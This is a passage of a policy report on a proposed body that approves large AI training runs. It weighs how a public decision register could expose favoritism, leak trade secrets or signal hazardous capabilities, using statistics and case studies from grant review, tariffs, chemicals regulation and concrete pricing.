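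The body can also favor one bloc without refusing the other's applications more often. It might approve 80% of applications from each bloc but tell only Y's developers to halve the size of their runs. Or it might exempt a whole class of work that X's developers happen to do, so they never have to apply for those jobs. To detect this, outsiders need the conditions attached to each approval and a list of exemptions, with the sponsoring state for each.

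Developers who never apply are the hardest to count because they leave no file. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S.-China Trade* (2021) that fewer than half of the product categories under the tariffs drew any request for exemption. Many importers presumably did not need one, but others may have thought they had no chance. Eldes and colleagues accounted for this by estimating how likely each company was to apply, given its characteristics, and adjusting their results.

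An approving body under the MIRI draft would have a better starting point, since operators must declare every sizeable cluster of chips. If two countries had similar numbers of chips but one filed a tenth as many applications, someone should find out why. A log of informal enquiries would also help. Expectations can also hide favoritism, because developers who are confident of approval may submit weak applications and so lower their own approval rate.

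Outsiders also need some measure of each application's merit or risk, to judge which applications were alike. This measure should not come only from the reviewers. If an inspector rates Y's runs as riskier out of prejudice, a comparison of runs with equal ratings will make the inspector look fair. FLOP is useful because other people can check it, and they can also check the type of data and the security of the facility to some extent. A reviewer's overall risk score is worth publishing only alongside such facts.

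### How many decisions a comparison of rates needs

Even with all these fields, the body may decide too few cases for outsiders to distinguish favoritism from chance statistically. If the body approved ten of Y's twelve applications, the underlying approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

Statisticians usually make two choices before testing for a difference. They choose a significance level, commonly 5%, which is how often the test will report a difference when none exists. They also choose the power, commonly 80%, which is how often the test will notice a difference of a given size when it does exist. Call the two true approval rates p and q, and their average m. The number of applications needed from each bloc is then roughly

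n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. For rates of 80% and 60%, the numerator is about 3.25 and the denominator is 0.04, so the test needs 82 applications from each bloc. For rates of 80% and 70%, the denominator falls to 0.01 and the test needs 294 from each. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. A body might also add random noise to published counts to protect applicants, which would raise the number further.

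If a body decides 30 large runs a year, 15 from each bloc, outsiders would need five and a half years of decisions to detect the larger gap and almost twenty to detect the smaller one. With a single year's decisions, the test would detect a gap of 80% against 60% only about one time in five, and it would be reliable only for a gap as wide as 80% against 30%. Pooling several years would provide more cases, but the criteria would probably change in the meantime, so the cases would no longer be alike.

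These figures are optimistic because each application is counted as separate evidence. One developer may file many similar applications, and the body will probably decide them together, so ten near-identical applications from one developer provide little more evidence about favoritism than one does. In the tariff programme, about 4,800 companies and other organisations filed nearly 53,000 requests, and GAO mentions one company that filed more than 10,000.

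Outsiders who make enough comparisons will also find differences that are due to chance. If they sort the same decisions in twenty unrelated ways, such as by country, company size or type of data, and test each at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The body could make the opposite mistake by announcing that its approval rates do not differ significantly when it has too few cases to detect a difference.

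If the threshold were as low as the MIRI draft's, the body might decide enough cases a year for outsiders to detect moderate gaps. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it might decide only a few dozen, and outsiders would have to study individual cases.

### Comparing cases in pairs

Outsiders can instead look for pairs of applications that are alike on every stated criterion but come from different applicants. Applications A and B don't qualify because A is for a language model and B is for a biology model. But suppose a company in a Council state had also asked to train a model on genetic and protein sequences, with 4×10^22 FLOP and similar security, in the same month as B. If the body approved the company in 20 days and refused the university after 75, it would need to explain the difference.

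One such pair doesn't prove favoritism. Experts who review the same scientific work often disagree, so two fair inspectors might well reach different answers on similar files. Several pairs that favor the same bloc are stronger evidence. If identity makes no difference, each member of a pair with different answers is equally likely to get the better one. The chance that a particular bloc gets the better answer in all six of six such pairs is 1 in 64, and the chance that either bloc does is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Six pairs can therefore pass the usual 5% test, while a comparison of rates might need more than a hundred applications.

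Outsiders first have to find the pairs, and they could easily choose the ones that suit their case. A trade association for Y's developers, for example, will remember every refusal that looks unfair. The matching rule should therefore be fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes, for example "same type of data, FLOP within a factor of two, filed within 60 days". The published fields also have to be detailed enough, since one run listed under "biological sequences" could involve crop genes and another human viruses. More detail improves the matching but also reveals more about each applicant's work. Published reasons for a denial would help outsiders judge whether two applications were really comparable.

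### Do favored applicants' jobs turn out worse?

Outsiders can also compare what happens after approval, which economists call an outcome test. If the body accepts risks from X that it would not accept from Y, X's approved jobs should cause more trouble on average. Outsiders need only a record of what later went wrong, such as violations of conditions, emergency pauses or dangerous abilities in the finished models, and don't have to know exactly what the reviewers saw.

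However, the test can mislead when the two blocs' applications carry different risks. Suppose the body approves any run with less than a 10% chance of a serious violation. All of X's applications carry an 8% chance, while half of Y's carry 2% and the other half 20%. The body approves all of X's applications and the safer half of Y's, and 8% of X's approved jobs later lead to serious violations, compared with 2% of Y's. The body appears to have held X to a looser standard, even though it applied the same 10% limit to both blocs.

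The error can also hide real favoritism. Suppose the body accepts risks of up to 20% from X but only 5% from Y. X files 90 applications with a 1% risk and 10 with a 15% risk, while Y files 100 with a 4% risk. The body approves them all. On average, 2.4% of X's jobs go wrong, compared with 4% of Y's, so X looks safer even though the body allows it four times as much risk.

The test goes wrong because it averages over all cases, while favoritism affects the borderline ones. It would be better to compare only the jobs that each bloc barely got approved. The body would have to disclose which jobs those were, for example by recording that an inspector at first withheld consent.

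Serious violations would also, one hopes, be rare, and telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes more than 1,100 approved jobs from each bloc, by the same formula as before. The test also requires the body to inspect all jobs equally closely. Under the MIRI draft, military sites may get lighter checks, so their jobs could appear to cause fewer violations only because fewer inspectors were there to find them. For a small register of large runs, the outcome test is therefore probably less useful than matched pairs.

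### Swedish grant reviewers

In 1995 the Swedish Medical Research Council had 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Eleven committees of five reviewers scored the applicants from 0 to 4 on scientific competence, the relevance of their proposals and the quality of their methods. The council kept the scores secret. Two medical researchers at Göteborg University requested them under Sweden's freedom-of-information law, and the council refused. The researchers appealed, and a court ruled that the scores were official documents.

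Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, mainly examined whether the council treated women fairly, and concluded that it did not. Their results also included a clear test of favoritism. They measured each applicant's scientific output in six ways, using publications and citations. They then compared the competence scores of people with similar output using regression, a method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant.

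Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than applicants of the same sex and output without one. This happened even though the council barred reviewers from scoring people they were connected with, so the bonus must have come from their colleagues. The paper expresses its size in "impact points", which add up the standing of the journals in which a person has published. An applicant without connections needed 67 more points to get the same score as a connected one, and the average applicant had only 40 in total. (The statistical margin is wide, from 29 to 105 points.)

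Several disclosures made the finding possible. The council released scores for all 114 applicants, including the 94 who got nothing. Its forms recorded which applicants had ties to which reviewers. The applications included names and publication lists, so the researchers could check applicants' output in public databases instead of relying on the reviewers' opinion of it. The scores also showed small differences among applicants with the same outcome, which yes-or-no decisions would have hidden. Publishing graded assessments could similarly help outsiders examine a body that makes few decisions.

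Wennerås and Wold found that connected applicants had higher output on average, but received a bonus on top of what that output would justify. Training in the best laboratories could explain the bonus only if it made these applicants better in ways that the measure of output missed. That is possible, because journal standing is a crude guide to competence. The model accounted for just under half of the variation in scores, so reviewers may have known relevant things that it left out. The paper also reports few connected applicants, 12% of the women and 13% of the men, which is about 14 people.

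The result for connections did hold up in a later study. Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on newer applications for medical research grants in Sweden. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer still had an advantage, of about 15%, although women scored somewhat higher than comparable men, the reverse of the original finding. The later study makes it harder to dismiss the original bonus as a chance result based on 14 people.

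Wennerås and Wold also addressed a common argument for secrecy, that good reviewers will not serve if outsiders can read their scores. Two years after the court ruling, they reported that reviewers had not left the committees in large numbers. This is only mild reassurance, because inspectors who judge AI workloads for rival governments would face heavier pressure than people who award fellowships.

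### American tariff exemptions

The tariff programme offers a much larger test. For each request, the public record included the company's name, the product code, whether substitutes were available outside China, the filing and decision dates, and the outcome. USTR had said it would consider the harm the tariff would do to American interests, the availability of substitutes, and the product's importance to China's industrial strategy. It granted about 13% of the requests.

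Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether political donations also mattered. They started with all 52,747 requests and matched the companies' names to records of donations and lobbying. They used donations from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so companies could not have donated to win exemptions. They kept only requests from publicly traded companies with complete data, which left 7,015, of which USTR had approved 1,022.

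Companies that had donated more to Republicans, who held the presidency, were more likely to be approved, and those that had donated more to Democrats were less likely. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between companies) in Republican donations was associated with a rise of 3.9 percentage points in the chance of approval, and one in Democratic donations with a fall of 3.4 points. These are large effects when the average chance was 14.6%. Fotak and colleagues regard the penalty for Democratic donors as their strongest evidence of political favors. Lobbying might help an agency by giving it information, but it is hard to see how a past donation to the other party would leave the agency with less.

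The finding depended on the public record including denials, applicants' answers on some of the stated criteria, and applicants' names. Without the denials, the researchers would have had nothing to compare the approvals with. They used the answers to account for the strength of each request. The test would have been impossible if the register had replaced names with code numbers, because USTR did not record donations and the names were needed to look them up elsewhere. No agency is likely to publish a field for political loyalty, so outsiders need names to check for it themselves.

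The record also allowed something close to a matched-pair test. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2024), an online appendix to the article, examines only cases where several companies asked about the same product code and received different answers. Among these 1,836 requests, the penalty for Democratic donors was clear, but the advantage for Republican donors was weaker and not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The appendix also notes that one code can cover different products, and USTR officials may have relied on more detailed descriptions.

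Other researchers have used the same record to argue that donations made no difference. Eldes and colleagues analysed all 52,746 requests in their data, including those from private companies, and found no sign that USTR preferred Republican donors. They also confirmed that lobbying helped. Companies that lobbied on these tariffs were 10 to 16 percentage points more likely to be approved than similar companies that did not, and the effect was much stronger for large companies. Eldes and colleagues think officials had a limited number of exemptions to give and used lobbying as a signal of which companies the tariffs would hurt most.

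The two studies ran slightly different tests. Fotak and colleagues measured donations relative to company size. Eldes and colleagues used the logarithm of the donation amounts and mainly tested whether lobbying worked better for donors. When Fotak and colleagues used unscaled amounts in their appendix, their results were weaker. Their article also contradicts itself about products on China's strategic list. In one table, 62% of approved requests are for these products, but a footnote describes such requests as "virtually never approved". The effect of donations also appears in a version of the analysis that leaves out the list, so the contradiction does not overturn the main result, but it is a reason for some caution.

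Researchers also disagree about geography. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg, in *Section 301 and politics*, found that approval was more likely in counties with a higher Republican vote. Eldes and colleagues compared states and found that companies in those that had voted for Trump did, if anything, slightly worse.

A third group, Davin Chor, Matthew Grant and Bingjing Li, used the dates and the reasons for denial. *Exclusions for Sale?* (Xie, 2025), a summary of their research, reports that USTR was more likely to approve requests that came through a representative, had a supporting letter or were backed by lobbying. USTR also took longer over such requests, and when it denied them it was less likely to cite missing information. This fits with well-resourced companies making better cases. That would not be favoritism under the definition used here, though the two might look much the same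 to a small company that couldn't afford a lawyer.

Eldes and colleagues also found that USTR refused most requests from companies that owned subsidiaries in China, even when those companies lobbied. Ownership was not a stated criterion, so this looks like worse treatment because of who the applicant was. But harm to American interests was a stated criterion, and officials may have reasoned that helping such a company would do less for American workers. The criteria are broad enough to allow both readings, so data on outcomes cannot settle whether the refusals fit the definition of favoritism.

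Overall, there is strong evidence that lobbying brings some advantage. The evidence for political reward and punishment is suggestive but still disputed. A fairly open register let several independent teams challenge one another's conclusions, which is valuable, but the teams did not reach agreement.

Some problems were visible only in USTR's internal files. GAO examined 16 randomly chosen files and found that staff had handled several requests from one company inconsistently. One file contained no explanation of the final decision. Sixteen files are too few to estimate how common such lapses were. Inconsistency is not the same as favoritism, but it makes favoritism easier to hide because special treatment for one company can look like another inconsistency.

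Transparency also did not prevent the favors that Fotak, Lee and colleagues believe they found. In a summary for general readers, they write that "transparency is not a cure". They contrast the programme with one for steel and aluminium tariffs, which an inspector general oversaw. Among 14,671 requests there, they found no link between political spending and approval. The comparison is imperfect, because that programme approved almost 89% of the requests in their sample and so had fewer favors to give, and other researchers who studied more than 163,000 steel requests found that lobbying did matter. USTR made its last decisions on the original requests in August 2020, but the journal articles that dispute whether it played favorites did not appear until 2025. An AI developer that lost a year to an unfair refusal would need an answer much sooner.

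## What would competitors learn from a public register?

The researchers who tested the American tariff programme for favoritism used a public record of company names, dates and refusals, which competitors could also read. A developer whose training run appears in a public register may object that rivals will learn its costs, methods or plans. Some of those objections will be sound, and an approving body needs a way to tell which.

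### The test for a trade secret

Keeping something secret does not by itself make it a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for American juries, sets three conditions:

- People who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- The information has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

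The U.S. Code (2021) definition of a trade secret covers nearly every kind of business, scientific and technical information, so a developer could try to claim any field of its decision record as one. European law uses much the same three conditions. *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), an analysis by the advocacy group Open Future, points out that European law also lets governments require disclosure of a genuine trade secret when the public interest justifies it. An industry association had argued that the EU should protect AI developers' secrets "at all costs", which goes further than the law does.

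AI companies clearly guard their plans, so most disputes would be about whether rivals could find the information elsewhere and whether it is worth anything to them. The table applies those two questions to Application A, the company's approved language model. No court has ruled on a register like this, so the last column is a judgment about how a claim would probably fare.

| Field | What a rival could infer from A's entry | Strength of a trade-secret claim |
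|---|---|---|
| Applicant and sponsoring state | The company is training a new model | Weak, unless the project itself is secret |
| Filing, decision and computing dates | When the model might come out | Strong before release, weak after |
| FLOP | Rough cost and scale of the run | Fairly strong before release, weaker after |
| Facility | Who supplies the computing, and perhaps at what price | Depends on whether the contract is public |
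| Purpose | Very little, since many companies train language models | Weak |
| Data type | Very little from "text and computer code" | Weak, but strong for the details of a private dataset |
| Outcome | The run may go ahead | Weak |
| Reasons | The methods are all on the whitelist | Weak, but strong for a list of the methods |
| Reviewers | Nothing about the company | None |

### Working out the cost from the FLOP

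A rival can turn A's 5×10^23 FLOP into a cost with one division. Real training jobs achieve only part of an H100's rated speed of 10^15 operations a second. If A's developer achieves 40%, each chip completes 1.44×10^18 operations an hour, and the run takes

5×10^23 ÷ (1.44×10^18) ≈ 347,000 chip-hours

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $0.7 million. This estimate is rough, since the run would cost about $0.4 million at 50% utilization and $1.50 per chip-hour, but about $1.4 million at 30% and $3. It also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which may well cost more than the final run. A rival would learn roughly how much the company is investing but not its profit margin.

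Rivals could also guess at the size of the model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing is about twenty tokens per parameter. By that rule, A would have about 65 billion parameters and learn from 1.3 trillion tokens. But a company that wanted a model that was cheap to run could train 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens for almost the same FLOP, so a rival couldn't tell from the FLOP figure which kind of product was coming.

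If the register also gave the size of the dataset, the rival could calculate the number of parameters directly. The body therefore can't judge each field separately, because a rival may be able to work out a third number from two that look harmless. Belfield hoped that outsiders would check companies' figures against one another in this way, and competitors can make the same comparisons.

### Dates, data and methods

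Dates are more sensitive than cost. A thousand H100s would finish A in about two weeks at 40% utilization, or six days at full speed. A rival who knows the start date and the rough number of chips can estimate when training will end, then add the company's usual testing time to estimate the release window. Belfield notes that companies may fear competitors will change their own plans to beat that date, and that competition authorities sometimes treat release dates and cost structures as sensitive. Once the model is on sale, rivals gain little from knowing when training started.

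For data, the level of detail matters most. Open Future argues that datasets anyone can download are not secret, and neither are public tools for cleaning them. Even a summary of a private dataset may be worth little to competitors, because they can't rebuild the data from it. The group accepts that a detailed account of how a company collected its data may deserve protection. The entry "text and computer code" is far less detailed than that. Application B's entry, "genetic and protein sequences", would reveal more, since fewer developers work on such models and a rival could more easily guess the intended product.

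A's methods are probably its most valuable secret, and they could leak even if the register omits them. Suppose A's developer has invented a better training technique and asks the Technical Body to add it to the MIRI draft's whitelist. If the technique appears on a published whitelist a week before A's approval, rivals will learn that it exists, that it works well enough to use, and probably whose it is. But outsiders need a dated history of the whitelist to tell whether somebody has bent the criteria. Publishing that history would therefore help expose favoritism but could also reveal secrets, and removing A's name from the register would do little to resolve this conflict.

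### What rivals can already see

Competitors can already learn a good deal about large data centres, and information they can readily get elsewhere fails the first condition of the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that houses xAI's Colossus computer. Satellite pictures show the site's electrical substations, gas turbines and cooling towers. The research group Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at between 200 and 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300 megawatts. The local utility had also announced how much electricity it was supplying and when it expected to supply more.

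Pictures can also show that a company's own account is wrong. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. Satellite images from earlier that month showed that it had not finished laying the foundations. In Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines when xAI had been offered permits for 15.

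But the pictures show only the buildings, so an analyst cannot see the chips or tell whether they are training a model, answering customers' questions or standing idle. The method is better for tracking construction than operation, because once a site is running, the main visible sign of activity may be cars in the car park. A satellite launched in March 2026 can photograph heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which might eventually show how heavily a site is being used, but the federation presents this only as a subject for future research.

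The method also works poorly for small sites. The federation's study covers data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. A thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 1.5 megawatts, so A would use at most about 3% of such a site, and nobody could pick it out from above. Rivals probably already know the building and capacity behind a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a register would mainly add the job's timing and purpose. Nearly everything it published about a run of A's size would be new to them. A body with a low threshold would therefore publish more new information for competitors, although each entry would usually be worth less to them.

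### How drug companies react to rivals' failures

Evidence from medicine suggests that companies act on news of a rival's failure, though they may learn something from a register without acting on it. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 drug projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. Krieger measured how often companies abandoned their own projects in the months after a competitor announced that it had dropped one.

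The reaction depended on how similar the two projects were. If the competitor's failed drug treated the same disease by the same biological mechanism, companies became more than twice as likely to abandon their own. On average, about 1.2% of surviving projects ended each quarter, so most projects continued despite the increase. If the competitor's drug used the same mechanism against a different disease, the rate of abandonment rose by 18%. The failure of a drug that treated the same disease by a different mechanism made no difference on average.

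Similar drugs may fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, even if companies don't know about each other's failures. Krieger therefore checked the three quarters before each failure was announced and found no unusual rise in abandonments. He estimates that companies would have run 3.7% more quarters of phase II trials if they had not learned from competitors' failures, and that this learning redirected more than $2 billion of research spending.

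By this evidence, A's approval is among the least useful things a rival could read. Rivals would learn more from what happened afterwards, since a decision record contains estimated and actual FLOP. If A's developer planned 5×10^23 FLOP and stopped at 1×10^23, competitors working on similar models would suspect that the approach had failed. Withdrawals and pauses could give similar hints. But outsiders need some of the same facts to detect favoritism.

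The effect may well be weaker in AI. Trials of two drugs with the same mechanism test the same hypothesis about the human body, whereas a training run can fail because of a programming error from which other developers learn nothing. Sharing failures also benefits society, because companies stop spending money on work that others have shown to be hopeless, but it disadvantages the developer that paid for the failed work.

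Developers who try something new probably lose the most from disclosure. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) linked drug candidates to chemically similar drugs that companies developed later, and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successes (*Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*). If AI research works the same way, a register that described unusual projects in detail would help imitators most where the original developer had taken the greatest risk.

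### When openness raised the price of concrete

Publication can also lead rivals to compete less. In October 1993 Denmark's Competition Council, the national antitrust authority, decided to publish the prices that individual companies charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete. The companies already posted list prices, but they gave customers confidential discounts, typically 25% to 31%. The council hoped builders would use the real prices to shop around, which would push prices down.

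Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that prices instead rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while general inflation was 1% to 2%. The change was clearest around Aarhus, where four plants supplied most of the market. The council released its first figures in April 1994, and by July prices there had risen by 20% to 25%. The plants' prices, which had varied by up to 30% around the average, ended up within about 2% to 4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared.

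A secret discount lets a seller win a customer before its rivals can respond. Once the council published the prices each seller actually charged, a company that cut its price could expect the others to notice and match it, so it had less to gain from cutting. The companies did not need to meet or make an agreement for this to work, and even figures about three months old were recent enough.

Albaek and colleagues considered whether a shortage or rising costs could explain the higher prices. Building work was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. But production was still below its 1991 level, and plants had used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994. The price of cement, the main raw material, fell. These facts count against both explanations. The evidence is still limited, because the economists had no prices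 from before publication began and none from regions where the council published nothing. They also cite studies of American railways, which found that freight rates rose after Congress required railways to disclose contract terms. The council stopped publishing concrete prices in 1996.

A register of training runs would not contain prices, and training a model is much less routine than delivering concrete. A closer parallel to the Danish concrete case would be a body that approved inference jobs and published each company's computing every quarter. A few large providers could then see who was adding capacity to serve customers and who was holding back. If none of them expanded, none would need to cut prices to fill idle chips. Belfield argues that publishing sensitive information should not raise the competition-law concerns that passing it privately to selected competitors might. He may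 be right about the law, but when Denmark's antitrust authority published concrete prices, customers still seem to have paid more.

AI companies that used a register to watch one another would settle on the pace that suited their profits. Some people consider the race dangerous and would welcome a register that helped the companies slow down together, but their concern is an argument for setting a limit openly, not for letting the companies choose their own pace.

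### Claims of secrecy that nobody checks

Applicants would decide which information to claim as secret, and they have a strong incentive to claim too much. The US has decades of experience with such claims under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The law requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical, and EPA can restrict the chemical. The company may mark parts of its notice as confidential business information, a category that includes trade secrets.

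In 2005 GAO reported that about 95% of these notices contained some information that the company claimed as confidential. EPA had the resources to challenge only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of the challenged claims. The withdrawals show that companies had made claims they were not willing to defend, but they don't show that most claims were false, because EPA picked claims that it already suspected.

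Denison (2010), in *Worse than we thought*, describes a 1992 study commissioned by EPA that shows how confidentiality claims became more common. Until 1982 EPA required companies to justify each claim when they made it, and about 70% of notices kept the chemical's identity secret. EPA then dropped the requirement, and by 1990 the share had reached 92%. Companies faced no penalty for a false claim, while EPA staff could face criminal penalties for wrongfully disclosing information claimed as confidential, even if it did not qualify for protection. One company had hidden both its own name and a chemical's name in a report of a health risk. When EPA asked why, the company replied that the effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to avoid unnecessary concern, which is a wish to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect a trade secret.

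Denison works for an environmental group that campaigned for stricter rules, but the study also draws a comparison with a different law, which requires American factories to report the toxic substances they release. In 1988 companies filed more than 70,000 of those forms and made 23 trade-secret claims, or about one for every 3,000 forms. That law limited claims to a few items, required a justification and a senior official's signature for each, and punished false ones. Factory releases are probably less sensitive than a new product's formula, so these rules can't explain the whole difference, but it is so large that they probably explain a good part of it.

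Since Congress tightened the chemicals law in 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims*, a law firm's guide, they must certify that they have protected the information, that no federal law requires its disclosure, that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not readily discover it by taking the product apart. Within 90 days, EPA must review every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on sale and at least a quarter of most other claims.

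The reviews have uncovered many weak confidentiality claims. According to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, the agency had decided 10,693 cases by April 2025. It rejected every claim it reviewed in 28% of those cases and some of the claims in another 11%. Some companies may have lost because of poor paperwork rather than because their information was worthless to rivals. EPA publishes a spreadsheet of these decisions that gives each case's number, its outcome and a short reason. A regulator can evidently publish refusals routinely, at least when it is refusing requests for secrecy rather than for permission.

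Reviewing claims takes a lot of work. EPA lists 17,364 cases as still under review, although its other totals imply about 7,500. Even 7,500 cases would take nearly four years to clear at the agency's average pace since 2016. An approving body that promised to check every claim would need enough staff to do it, or its register would fill with blanks that no one had checked.

Most confidentiality claims under the reformed law also expire after ten years unless the company justifies an extension. The first claims reached that limit in June 2026, and Steptoe's *EPA prepares for TSCA CBI sunset amid industry concerns and litigation* reports that EPA expects the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. Industry representatives told GAO in 2005 that renewing claims after five years or more would not be disruptive. Ten years would be far too long for A, because its start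 date loses most of its commercial value when the model goes on sale.

EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration* lists several kinds of information that companies can still keep confidential without justifying the claim or having it expire, including manufacturing processes, customers' names, specific uses and production volumes. An approving body should be careful about copying that list. Production volume most closely corresponds to a job's FLOP figure, and specific use to its purpose. If developers could withhold both without giving a reason, outsiders would lose two of the fields they most need to find comparable applications.

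### The Argus Leader ruling

A register might leave out a field that a journalist or a rejected applicant wants to see. If the body were an American agency, that person could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records with certain exceptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and a broader category, commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential". The Supreme Court expanded that broader category in 2019.

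The case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received through the food-stamp programme. By then, nearly every lower court had followed a 1974 decision that required an agency withholding such information to show that its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. According to the ABA's *Trade Secret Case Law Report* (2019), the Supreme Court held that Exemption 4 contains no such requirement. An agency may withhold such information if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same.

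Under the older approach, an agency that refused to release A's FLOP would have had to explain how a rival could use the number to hurt the company. Under the new approach, it would be enough that the company habitually keeps the number secret and the agency promised confidentiality. This test is much easier for a developer to pass, and the developer controls the first condition. The reformed chemicals law is stricter because it still requires companies to certify substantial competitive harm.

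The ruling would not prevent a public register. It interprets an exemption in an American statute that would not bind an international body, and Congress could order an American body to publish particular fields. Either body could also tell developers before they apply which fields it will publish, and make no promise to keep those private. It would then not have to argue about the same fields in every case.

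### Secrets in the body's own hands

A field withheld from the public can still reach competitors. Chemical companies told EPA that sharing their confidential information even with American state governments could increase the risk of rivals obtaining it. The MIRI draft carries a similar risk because it requires records to be shared with the American and Chinese governments.

An official who quietly gave A's start date and FLOP to one competitor would give that company an advantage over all the others. This would also be favoritism, but nobody could detect it from approval rates or matched pairs, because it would not affect any decision. If the body publishes a field, no official can sell it or give it away as a favor. For fields that deserve secrecy, the draft's log of who has read an applicant's code and data could be extended to cover the whole decision record. If a rival seemed to know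 too much, an investigator could start by checking who had read that record.

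## When does a published decision reveal a dangerous capability?

A rival could use the record of Application A, the approved language model, to plan a product launch. Publishing the record of Application B is a more serious worry. In that invented case, an inspector refused a university's biology model because it could help someone design a pathogen. If the body published the refusal and the reason, people who wanted to make a pathogen could read them.

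### Instructions, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) examines how true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom calls information a data hazard when its details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. For example, a physicist who hears that splitting atoms could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Knowing that somebody has already built one can also help, because it shows that such a bomb can work.

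An attention hazard can arise even from facts that anyone can look up. A person who wants to do harm has countless methods to search through, and an expert who singles out an especially effective one shortens the search. Bostrom adds that clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

A register would rarely create a data hazard, since nobody has proposed publishing training code or model weights in one. Even Plan A keeps weights closed. But a single line could convey a dangerous idea or draw attention to one.

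How much readers learn depends on the kind of decision. Readers of A's approval learn only that reviewers saw no great danger in a language model. If the body approved a biology model, readers would probably think the model's method safer than before. Conditions on an approval are riskier to publish. If the body let a developer train a model only after removing one family of viruses from its data, readers would know which family had worried the reviewers. A denial reveals whether reviewers saw a danger only if the body publishes the reason, because the MIRI draft also lets staff refuse a run when they don't get enough access to the data.

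Pausing a training run may reveal more than any other decision, because staff who pause a run have seen signs of a dangerous capability in a partly trained model, while an inspector who refuses a training job is predicting what a model could do. Readers of the pause notice would learn that somebody had probably already made the capability work.

### How far a denial should change someone's mind

Suppose an outsider knows roughly what method B's university planned to use, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the method would produce a dangerous capability. The outsider then reads that the body refused B on the ground that the model could help someone design a pathogen. How much this should change the outsider's mind depends on how often the body gives that ground when the method is dangerous and how often it does so when the method is not. Suppose the rates are 60% and 5%.

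Out of 1,000 such methods, 50 would be dangerous and 950 harmless. The body would give the specific ground when refusing 30 of the dangerous ones and about 48 of the harmless ones. Of those 78 refusals, 30 concern a dangerous method, so the outsider should now think the chance that the method is dangerous is about 39%.

The body could instead give a general safety code that also covers problems such as poor security at the data centre. Suppose it uses this code in 70% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. The code would then apply to 35 dangerous methods and 285 harmless ones, so the outsider's estimate would rise only to about 11%.

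In general, if p is the outsider's estimate before the denial, and the body gives a ground in a share a of dangerous cases and a share b of harmless ones, the new estimate is

pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)b]

The ratio of a to b determines how strong the evidence is. It is 12 for the specific ground and about 2.3 for the general code. All these figures are assumptions. The table shows how the answer changes when some of them change, and its headings give a and b as percentages.

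| Estimate before the denial | General code (70% and 30%) | Specific ground from cautious reviewers (60% and 20%) | Specific ground from accurate reviewers (60% and 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| 5% | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| 20% | 37% | 43% | 75% |
| 50% | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 99% |

Outsiders learn more from a denial when the reviewers are more accurate. Reviewers who cite the hazard in 20% of harmless cases reveal little more than they would by giving a general code, but they also turn away many applicants who have done nothing dangerous.

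The answer also depends on what skilled outsiders already know. An expert who was already 90% sure of the danger learns almost nothing from the decision, and a reader who started at 1% still thinks it unlikely. People in between learn the most, and with accurate reviewers the biggest jump in confidence is from about 22% to 78%. Before withholding a reason, the body should ask whether anyone is both unsure that the method works and able to use it. If specialists already discuss the method openly, withholding the reason gains little.

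Even with the general code, an outsider's estimate for B would probably be higher than 11%, because B's entry also lists its data as "genetic and protein sequences" and readers could guess which kind of safety problem the reviewers had in mind. If the body used the code for only 10% of harmless biology models, the estimate would rise to 27%.

Leaving the reason blank might not help either. If the body explained all its other refusals, it would leave blanks only where it would have given the specific ground, and readers would arrive at the same 39%. A vague label hides a hazard only if the body also uses it for many ordinary refusals.

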